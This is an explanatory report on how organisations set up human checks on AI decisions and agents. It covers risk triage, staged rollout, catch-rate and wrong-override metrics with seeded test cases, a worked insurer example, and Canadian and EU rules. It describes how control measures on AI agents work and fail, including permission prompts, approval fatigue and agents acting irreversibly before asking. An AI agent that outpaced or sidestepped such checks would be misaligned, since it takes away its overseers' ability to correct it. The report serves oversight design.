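# Preparing an Organisation for Human Oversight of AI Decisions: Risk Triage, Staged Rollout and Evaluation Criteria

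## What an oversight checkpoint is and what must be settled before it is used

Human oversight of AI means people watch what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Organisations often arrange this through an oversight checkpoint, a set point where a person can approve, change or stop an AI output or action before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies use checkpoints for decisions such as diagnoses and loans. A small insurance claim shows how one works.

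In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a system that handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. It has seven AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, often with access to other software. If a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours and the owner claims AUD 250, one agent plans the work and another guards the data. Others check that the policy covers the loss, that the weather matches the claim and that nothing points to fraud. Another calculates the payment, and the last writes a summary for an employee, who reads it and decides whether to pay. The employee's review comes less than five minutes after the claim is filed, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, published in November 2025.

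The employee's decision is the checkpoint, and the employee who makes it is the reviewer. Nemo has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so no money moves until the reviewer agrees. If Nemo paid claims by itself while an employee watched and could step in, it would have a human on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes a stricter version of this distinction from Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). In that version, a person in the loop helps to produce the decision, since no output appears without them, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. Only the second role counts as oversight in the strict sense. The distinction matters in practice because an employee who confirms every claim out of routine completes the process without correcting anything.

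Companies use the terms loosely. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, defines "human-in-the-loop" oversight as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene, which is closer to a human on the loop. It also describes Nemo differently from the November account. It says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and does not mention a person approving every payment. The two accounts may be compatible, but a checkpoint for all claims needs different staffing and testing from a checkpoint for rejections. In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically and sent claims to people when the system was uncertain.

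"Confirm" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean clicking a button or doing the assessment again. A Florida bill, Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), would have required the more demanding version. Before a claim was refused or reduced, a qualified professional would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of any AI, and also review the AI's output for accuracy. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*.

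### Single outputs, agents' actions and whole systems

Nemo's reviewer judges one finished output. An agent that edits files or moves money can do damage halfway through a job even when the final result looks fine, so its reviewer has to approve actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lapses at the end of the session. It also needs permission to run a command on the computer. That permission lasts for the whole project, but the software prompts the user again if a later command of the same type looks suspicious. It explains complicated commands in plain language, for instance that a command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged.

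*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways a request for approval can start: rules that designers set in advance for particular actions, requests an agent makes when the user's intent is unclear, and escalations by the software that coordinates the agents, for example when costs mount up. Only the preset rules work without the software first detecting a problem. This matters because a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand over to a person, as the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out.

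The timing and number of requests also matter. If an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the exchange is "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

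Some failures cannot be seen at any single checkpoint because each case looks ordinary on its own. A tool may slowly get worse, for example, or treat one group of people worse than another. Finding such failures takes periodic review of the whole system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects its report on one patient. A system designer tracks its performance over many patients and retrains it if it drifts, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. Periodic review does not replace the radiologist, because it usually relies on decisions that have already taken effect. The EDPS warns that where staff look only at a sample, errors in the remaining cases may go unnoticed.

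### Four tasks, in order

The first step is risk triage, which means sorting AI uses, decisions or single actions by possible harm to decide how much human review each gets. IMDA separates the severity of an error from its likelihood. Severity depends on factors such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo the change. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted outside data.

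The software company Dayos did this for its own IT requests before its agent went live. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to sign it off. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Triage can therefore leave a job entirely to people, an option that is easy to forget when discussing where to add a reviewer.

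In the food claim, triage would probably treat payments and refusals differently, because a mistaken payment costs the insurer AUD 250, while a mistaken refusal leaves the loss with a customer who may never contest it. The stakes are much higher in health insurance. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* noted in May 2026 that AI can help insurers make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement". Some US states now restrict this. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

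The next part is staged rollout, which extends a system step by step, with a decision to continue, change or stop at each step. An organisation can begin with a silent trial, in which the AI runs on live cases and staff record its output without using it. It can then limit who uses the system, which tools the system can reach and what it can affect. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited all of these when it introduced AI coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use the agents, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its controls against attack. The rollout then extends to developers in other agencies, and after them to outside contractors.

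In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected that role to shrink to a human on the loop. One participant spoke of building up confidence in order to "incrementally release the human". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses the same shift, provided that agents first demonstrate reliability. However, a clean record under full review may reflect a good AI or a good reviewer, and an organisation can tell which only if it has records of what the AI proposed before anyone corrected it.

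An organisation therefore needs to set acceptance criteria before each stage begins. These are measurable standards that the system and its reviewers must meet before the next stage, and they define how the organisation will know the check works. IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or modify the agent's actions, since very fast or very rare interventions may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The frequency of changes, or override rate, is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change, whether rightly or wrongly, and is easy to collect but hard to interpret.

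The override rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is correcting the AI's errors. If the AI gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, a reviewer who corrects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, and so does one who misses all 20 and changes 20 correct decisions to wrong ones. The catch rate, the share of AI errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects, is 100% for the first reviewer and zero for the second. The wrong-override rate, the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, is zero for the first and 20 out of 980, or about 2%, for the second.

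Both of these better measures require someone to know the right answers, which is usually difficult in daily work. An organisation can address this by placing seeded cases, which contain a known error, among real ones. The EDPS recommends a version used in security screening as a model. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them.

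The standard also depends on what the organisation wants from its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the AI than either the person or the AI would alone. The third level requires reviewers to leave correct outputs unchanged as well as fix wrong ones, so the organisation needs to set a limit on wrong overrides as well as a target for the catch rate.

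The remaining task is to plan for redesign by deciding what will prompt a change. IMDA advises organisations to define the triggers for a change review, such as a new model version, a shift in the business, worse performance or new legal requirements. Larger changes should receive deeper reviews. Rewording an instruction to the AI may need only a light check, a new model or more autonomy may need a full review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for a new risk assessment at once. Sometimes the human check itself needs changing. GovTech's first phase led it to reduce the load on the people approving agents' actions by letting users run agents in sealed-off environments where some commands no longer need constant approval.

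### What the four tasks assume

Before any of this can work, the organisation needs an inventory of its AI uses, because it cannot triage uses it has not listed. At a large company the list can be long; Allianz (2026) reported more than 900 AI uses on its internal register. Each use also needs a named owner. At PwC Singapore, where an AI system drafts sections of internal reports, the "use case owner" answers for its responsible use and for making sure that human oversight is in place, while a technical team watches for changes in the underlying models. Someone must also decide whether to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and that is hard to do unless the decision has been assigned to a particular person.

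Reviewers also need time, skill and authority. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but the EDPS recounts that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

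The last requirement is a log of what the AI proposed and what the reviewer did with it. Without this log, the organisation cannot calculate the catch rate or tell when a trigger for redesign has been met. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures. It is doubtful that insurers fully meet such requirements. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and Djiberou Mahamadou, 2026) argues that they need stronger vetting and monitoring of their AI tools.

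### Why adding a person is not enough

A reviewer with time and authority can still approve a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This bias includes failing to look for such evidence once the machine has given an answer.

Reviewers also bring their employer's priorities to the checkpoint, and they will not correct a decision they don't consider wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

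Long use may make matters worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents now have this effect on the people who supervise them. They wrote a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

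Having a human reviewer can itself cause harm. Managers may test a system less thoroughly because they expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes, and the reviewer may be blamed when it fails. Whether a check reduces harm depends on conditions such as what information and control the reviewer has, and what their motives are.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can identify the conditions a check must satisfy before it could reduce harm, but not how often real workplaces satisfy them. Laws and official guidance establish what organisations must do, or what regulators consider good practice, which is weak evidence that the practice works. For instance, IMDA revised its guide with feedback from more than 60 companies, but its case studies largely describe what companies do and include few measurements of how well their reviewers perform.

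Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong. The researchers could measure this drop because they knew the right answers, but reading 50 images in a study differs from routine clinical work. Clinical trials are closer to routine work because they compare ways of working on real patients. They can show whether patients fare better under a new arrangement, but often not which part of it made the difference.

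Operating records are more useful than surveys because they show what staff did rather than what people say their organisations do, but they can be hard to interpret. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Without knowing how often the system was right, nobody can tell from that figure whether the officers had good reason to trust it or had stopped judging for themselves.

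Inquiries can trace a failure from an organisation's targets to its employees' work, which no experiment can do. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. Because an inquiry starts from a failure, it cannot show how many other offices work under similar targets and still catch their errors.

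## When a human check reduces harm in theory

Robodebt's staff were formally responsible for checking decisions, but formal responsibility is not enough to stop a bad one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if they have causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know when and how to take it), self-control (they are in command of their own actions) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly).

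### Four conditions and how organisations break them

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects. The power a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff who use an AI to assess university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice. An organisation fails to meet this condition when it gives reviewers what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which nobody acts on an objection. Timing can also take away a reviewer's power. Suppose an insurer's payment system releases every decision at five o'clock, whether or not a reviewer has opened it. A reviewer who finds a mistake at ten past five can no longer use the override button to stop the wrong decision from reaching the customer.

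Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. If an insurer shows its reviewers only "refuse, not covered", without the customer's letter and policy, they cannot notice that the AI misread the policy. Sterz and colleagues see a similar gap in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight. It requires that overseers can interpret a system's output but does not mention its input.

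An organisation can also damage a reviewer's judgement by showing the AI's answer too early. A judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. Making people spend time thinking about a case before they decide seems to partly counter this, though they are less willing to accept a system that requires it.

Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep may lack it, but so may a healthy person in a badly designed job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Inattention is harder to avoid when the AI is nearly always right, because turning to other work is then a sensible use of attention. After a long spell without bad consequences, this can become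 a habit that psychologists call learned carelessness.

Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four conditions to see from outside. Few organisations set out to hire reviewers who mean harm, such as a racist who uses the override in an admissions system to mark down applicants of colour. An organisation can more easily give well-meaning reviewers conflicting duties. A hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the AI's unfairness will sometimes have to invite someone who looks weaker on paper to correct it. Paperwork can distort intentions too. If reviewers must file a report each time they override the AI, and expect difficulty explaining themselves, they may let a doubtful decision stand. But having to explain a decision can also make people more careful. An insurer could keep that benefit without discouraging overrides by asking reviewers for a short reason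 whether they accept or override the AI's decision.

In four workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where they had learned the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline marks. These accounts don't show how many errors participants caught, but they suggest that an instruction to check everything can quickly reduce people's motivation.

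According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for reducing a risk. A reviewer who lacks one of these is therefore not morally responsible for the harm that gets through, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a rule about legal liability.

How much knowledge or power is sufficient depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough in any particular case. They add that linking workplace factors to the four conditions will in some cases take considerable empirical research. The list of conditions is therefore most useful for finding reasons a check cannot work. An organisation that finds none still does not know how many errors its reviewers will catch.

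### Dividing oversight between several people

The four conditions describe one person, but a busy system usually needs several. Gaube and colleagues, who build on those conditions, distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the AI, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor the task layer and can step in, together with their tools, authority and procedures. One person can belong to both. A radiologist is in the task layer when she uses an AI report to diagnose a patient, and in the oversight layer when she corrects the report.

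Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight in the head-scan example. The radiologist who corrects a single report provides real-time oversight, the system designer who tracks many reports provides systemic oversight, and the compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties provides compliance oversight. In each, people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and watch the effect. They can also pass a problem on, as when a reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake asks a developer to find its cause.

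One of the paper's worked cases is a hiring system in which an AI transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and an inaccurate transcript can lower the score.

Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for monitoring. The information has to be available, so somebody has to measure transcription errors and show them to the hiring manager. The manager then has to detect the warning among a large number of applications, and interpret it correctly as a sign that the score may be too low, not that the applicant answered badly. Intervention has two preconditions. The manager needs the capability to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and the action has to be feasible. Ignoring the score is realistic only if the manager has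 time to watch the interview.

Separating these steps helps an organisation choose the right fix. For example, training will not help a manager catch the transcription errors if the screen never shows them.

The researchers turned the framework into a template where organisations record the goals and risks of the task, the AI's known failure modes, and the abilities and authority of its users. For each kind of oversight, organisations then record who does it, what tools they use and what rules they follow, which signals they watch and how often, and how they decide when to act. Teams of co-authors completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

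In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The completed template suggests this could happen because a technician and the compliance officers can each stop the scoring module at their own discretion, but no threshold requires either to do so. The hiring manager has to fill posts quickly as well as oversee the AI, which is the sort of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe. Finding such weaknesses on paper takes little effort, but the exercise tested whether people could use the template, not whether organisations that complete it go on to catch more errors.

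### What one review is worth

Even a reviewer who meets every condition costs money and sometimes changes a correct decision. For a single case, the expected value of a review is:

p·c·L − (1 − p)·w·M − k

Review prevents p·c·L of harm on average, where p is the probability that the AI is wrong, c is the catch rate and L is the loss that a correction averts. It adds (1 − p)·w·M of harm on average, where w is the wrong-override rate and M is the loss when a reviewer overrides a correct decision. The cost of the review itself is k.

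An invented insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day. Reviewers catch 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions. Each review takes six minutes and costs £5. For simplicity, we assume a wrong override does as much damage as an AI error. Most claims are small, but 500 a day involve serious sums, and the AI is wrong more often on those.

| | Routine claims | Serious claims |
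|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 9,500 | 500 |
| Probability that the AI is wrong | 1% | 4% |
| Loss from an AI error or a wrong override | £100 | £10,000 |
| Harm prevented per review | £0.70 | £280 |
| Harm added per review | £0.99 | £96 |
| Cost per review | £5 | £5 |
| Net value per review | −£5.29 | +£179 |
| Staff hours a day | 950 | 50 |

Reviewing a routine claim loses £5.29 on average. Training could not turn that into a gain, because even a perfect reviewer, who caught every error and never overturned a correct decision, would save £1 a claim and still cost £5. Reviewing a serious claim gains £179. Reviewing every claim takes 1,000 staff hours a day and gains the insurer about £39,000, while reviewing only the serious claims takes 50 hours and gains £89,500.

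The £179 gain falls to zero if the catch rate drops to about 25%, or if the wrong-override rate rises from 1% to just under 3%. On serious claims, correct decisions outnumber errors by 24 to one, so one extra percentage point of wrong overrides does as much damage as a 24-point drop in the catch rate. The gain also shrinks as the AI improves, and with the same reviewers it disappears once the AI's error rate on serious claims falls below about 1.5%.

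Giving the reviewer more power is therefore not always safer. Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that some aircraft manufacturers build flight systems that can overrule a pilot's input to prevent human error, while others leave the final decision to the pilot.

The catch rate also depends on how much time reviewers have for each claim. If the insurer had only 50 hours of reviewer time and divided it equally among all claims, each would get 18 seconds. Hardly anyone can check a claim against a policy that quickly, so adding the routine claims could make reviewing the serious ones useless.

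All this assumes that the insurer can tell which claims to send for review. It can easily see the size of a claim, but not the chance that the AI has got it wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set holds a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it holds several, a person chooses. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from such a set. Some sets will still contain only a wrong answer, which the system will act on without review.

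The result also depends on whose losses count. A wrongly refused claim may cost a customer £10,000 and save the insurer the same amount. An insurer that counted only its own losses would see no value in catching wrongful refusals. The formula also compares only AI decisions with and without review, so the insurer cannot rely on it to decide whether to use the AI at all.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

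The insurer can look up the cost of a review, but it has to estimate the catch rate. The AI makes about 20 errors on 500 serious claims a day, and finding them all would require someone to decide all 500 again, which takes another 50 hours. Using seeded cases takes less time. The insurer takes past claims on which experienced staff agree, attaches a wrong AI decision to each, and puts them in the ordinary queue unmarked. It records what the reviewer does and withdraws each case before any payment or letter goes out.

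If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but 20 cases leave a lot to chance. The 95% interval, a range built so that it contains the true rate about 95 times in 100, runs from roughly 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, it narrows to roughly 60% to 78%. (Both figures use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.)

The number of cases needed depends on the question. The insurer's serious reviews are worthwhile as long as the catch rate stays above about 25%, so even 14 catches in 20 cases is reassuring. But 20 cases are too few to show whether reviewers have improved from 60% to 70% since last year. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way takes more than 300 cases.

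The wrong-override rate needs a larger test because it is so small. If reviewers wrongly change one of 100 decisions that the insurer knows to be correct, the interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%, and the insurer loses money if the rate is above 2.9%. If they wrongly change 10 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is entirely below that threshold. An organisation that tests reviewers only on incorrect decisions will not measure this rate, and may praise reviewers who simply change a lot of decisions.

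Seeded cases can mislead in other ways. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. Adding 20 to one day's serious claims would double the number of errors in them and might keep reviewers unusually alert. Spreading them out at one per working day would take a month. An average catch rate of 70% may also combine one reviewer who catches nearly everything with another who catches fewer than half.

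Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend planting errors in the cases under review and measuring the share that reviewers catch. This is a test for what they call fictional human oversight, where a reviewer has the title but not the practical capacity to judge independently. They also recommend tracking average review time and override rates, and guaranteeing a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions. Their article is a proposal and reports no measurements.

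### Who has to show that the check works

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the burden of proof should fall on the organisation that wants to rely on a reviewer. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require, and concludes from the research that they mostly cannot.

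Green argues that an unproven human check makes a doubtful system look safe to adopt and lets those who chose it blame their staff. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put an inaccurate system into use.

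An organisation often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, yet then asks the same staff to identify its errors. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. If an organisation trusts an algorithm so little that it expects frequent overrides, Green recommends improving the algorithm or no longer using it.

Green would therefore presume that human oversight does not work until an agency shows otherwise. For high-stakes uses, the agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, because even a perfect reviewer would not fix their problems. For other uses, whether an algorithm belongs depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first in laboratory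 experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would also plan how to monitor that oversight after launch. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018.

If the algorithm would have improved on unaided staff, people get worse decisions while the organisation waits for proof. Green replies that an organisation can turn down one algorithm and still reform the service in other ways. That is true, but other reforms take time too, so the objection still partly holds where existing decisions are poor.

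Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about reviewers. They point to studies in which operators caught machine errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what makes it effective. Whoever is right about reviewers in general, the insurer has reason to test its own first, because the check is worth £179 a claim if they catch 70% of errors and nothing if they catch 25%, and it can't know their catch rate without measuring it.

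Laux agrees with Green that the solution is institutional design, and asks how to design institutions around reviewers who will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from democratic theory. Democracies build distrust of officials into their institutions, and the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that this gives citizens good reason to trust them. An organisation therefore has four problems to look for: incompetence and bad incentives among the people who help produce a decision, and the same two problems among those who correct it afterwards.

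Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. They apply mainly to public bodies, but the invented insurer could borrow from them by asking reviewers to give reasons for their decisions, appointing them for fixed periods, and letting customers appeal to someone outside the claims department.

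Using more than one reviewer needs more care. Suppose, using the insurer's figures, that two people review each serious claim, at double the cost, and their mistakes are independent. If either can override the AI, they catch 91% of errors but spoil about 2% of correct decisions, and the value of the check falls from £179 to £163. If both must agree to override it, they catch only 49% of errors but spoil almost no correct decisions, and the value rises slightly, to £185. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since both see the same AI answer, so the second reviewer adds less. A second reviewer may therefore not be the best use of the money, even though it is reasonable to distrust a single one.

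### Checklist or experiment

A regulator or auditor may want to know whether the insurer's check is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of finding out. The first is a checklist based on legal requirements. The paper suggests items drawn from Article 14, such as whether overseers know about their tendency to overtrust AI, have had adequate training and have a stop button. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions accurately.

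A checklist is quick and will expose a missing stop button. But the insurer could tick all three items even if its catch rate were 10%. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the organisation justifies it after the fact.

An experiment can test directly whether a human check reduces harm, but it requires people who know how to run studies with human participants, and results from one use of AI may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff could alter the result. This uncertainty may be hardest on small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department, and could discourage them from using AI.

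To reduce the effort of testing, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear. Green points out that researchers can also quickly test designs online with many members of the public, to find the worst ones before practitioners spend time on them. Tests with practitioners are still needed, because an experienced claims handler may immediately see what an untrained person misses.

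Cost is a weak reason for the large insurer to skip this test. Reviewing 100 seeded serious claims would take ten hours and cost £500, plus the cost of preparing them, while the check is supposed to be worth £89,500 a day. A small firm that handles ten serious cases a week and seeds one more would need almost two years to reach 100. It could stop at 20, after about five months, and get a rough idea of whether the check is worth keeping. It could also use evidence from elsewhere. Langer and colleagues think oversight requirements may need to draw on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

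Even with more money, an organisation could not use seeded cases to test reviewers on every important harm, because each case needs a right answer and some harms have no agreed one. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be met at once, so experts may disagree about whether an AI's ranking of job applicants contains an error. An organisation can still plant an undisputed fault, such as different scores for two identical applications. Reviewers who catch it are paying attention, but they may be no better than anyone else at judging the disputed rankings.

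## How laws and public-sector rules sort AI decisions by risk

Before an organisation tests its reviewers, it has to choose which decisions they will review. The invented insurer could choose by claim size. Governments have to compare decisions that have no common monetary measure, such as refusing a visa and stopping a benefit, and several have written rules for doing so. Canada scores answers to a questionnaire, the EU lists risky uses, the US budget office defines a category of "high-impact" AI, and Singapore advises organisations to sort AI agents' individual actions by risk.

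Suppose a benefits agency uses a machine-learning tool to check the incomes reported by 200,000 recipients against payroll records. Where the two differ, the tool may recommend stopping the payment, and an officer decides whether to stop it. If the tool is wrong and the officer follows its recommendation, a family may have no money for rent while it appeals. The four methods treat this tool quite differently.

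### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to assess any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. This includes tools that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data the system uses carry the most points (55), followed by those about the effects of the decision (52). The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

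The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements for each level.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system |
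| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Only a person |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 62 of these points (80%), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

Suppose the benefits tool scores 94 risk points, or 56% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where an officer must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 80, or 47%. That moves the tool to Level II, where it may stop payments without an officer. Departments earn mitigation points for work such as consultation, data quality checks and privacy protection. This work is useful, but it doesn't replace an officer who can see that a payroll record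 belongs to somebody else.

Unknown answers can have the same effect. Under the instructions, a team that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. If the benefits agency could not answer questions that would have added ten points, its score would be 84, just under 50%, and the tool would again be at Level II. An organisation that borrows this method would do better to give each unanswered question the highest score until someone finds the answer.

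Adding up points also lets mild answers offset severe ones. A system with the maximum score for its effects and for the type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. A real system is unlikely to score this way, but severe effects alone cannot take a system to Level III. A simple fix could be to assign any decision with hard-to-reverse effects to Level III, whatever its total.

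Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a tool that helps staff manage their Employment Insurance workload. The tool scored 30 and was rated Level I, which does not require outside experts to review the system. Working on benefit claims therefore does not by itself determine a tool's level.

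The 2023 wording requires a human to make the decision at the upper levels but does not describe what that person has to do. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that people at Levels III and IV review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and have the power to override it. It also proposes that departments document overrides and complaints and use them to find faults, which would give departments some of the records they need to evaluate a checkpoint. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), the officials who run the questionnaire call it a work in progress and have revised its scoring.

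### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk AI by category rather than by score. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as public authorities using AI to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, is also high-risk.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. A system can qualify for this exception by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, looking for departures from past decision patterns without replacing a person's assessment, or doing preparatory work. A program that turns scanned payslips into a table would probably qualify. The benefits tool probably would not, because a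 listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation.

A system's provider judges whether an exception applies and has to record its reasoning. The European Commission proposed that providers relying on an exception would no longer have to register their systems in the EU's public database. Negotiators rejected this and kept a lighter form of registration, according to the law firm Freshfields. Outsiders can therefore still see which systems their providers have classed as exempt.

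For a high-risk system, the Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the user. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 would require the benefits agency to keep the system's logs, tell recipients that it uses the tool, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Article 27 would require the agency to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment would have to cover which groups the tool may harm, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong.

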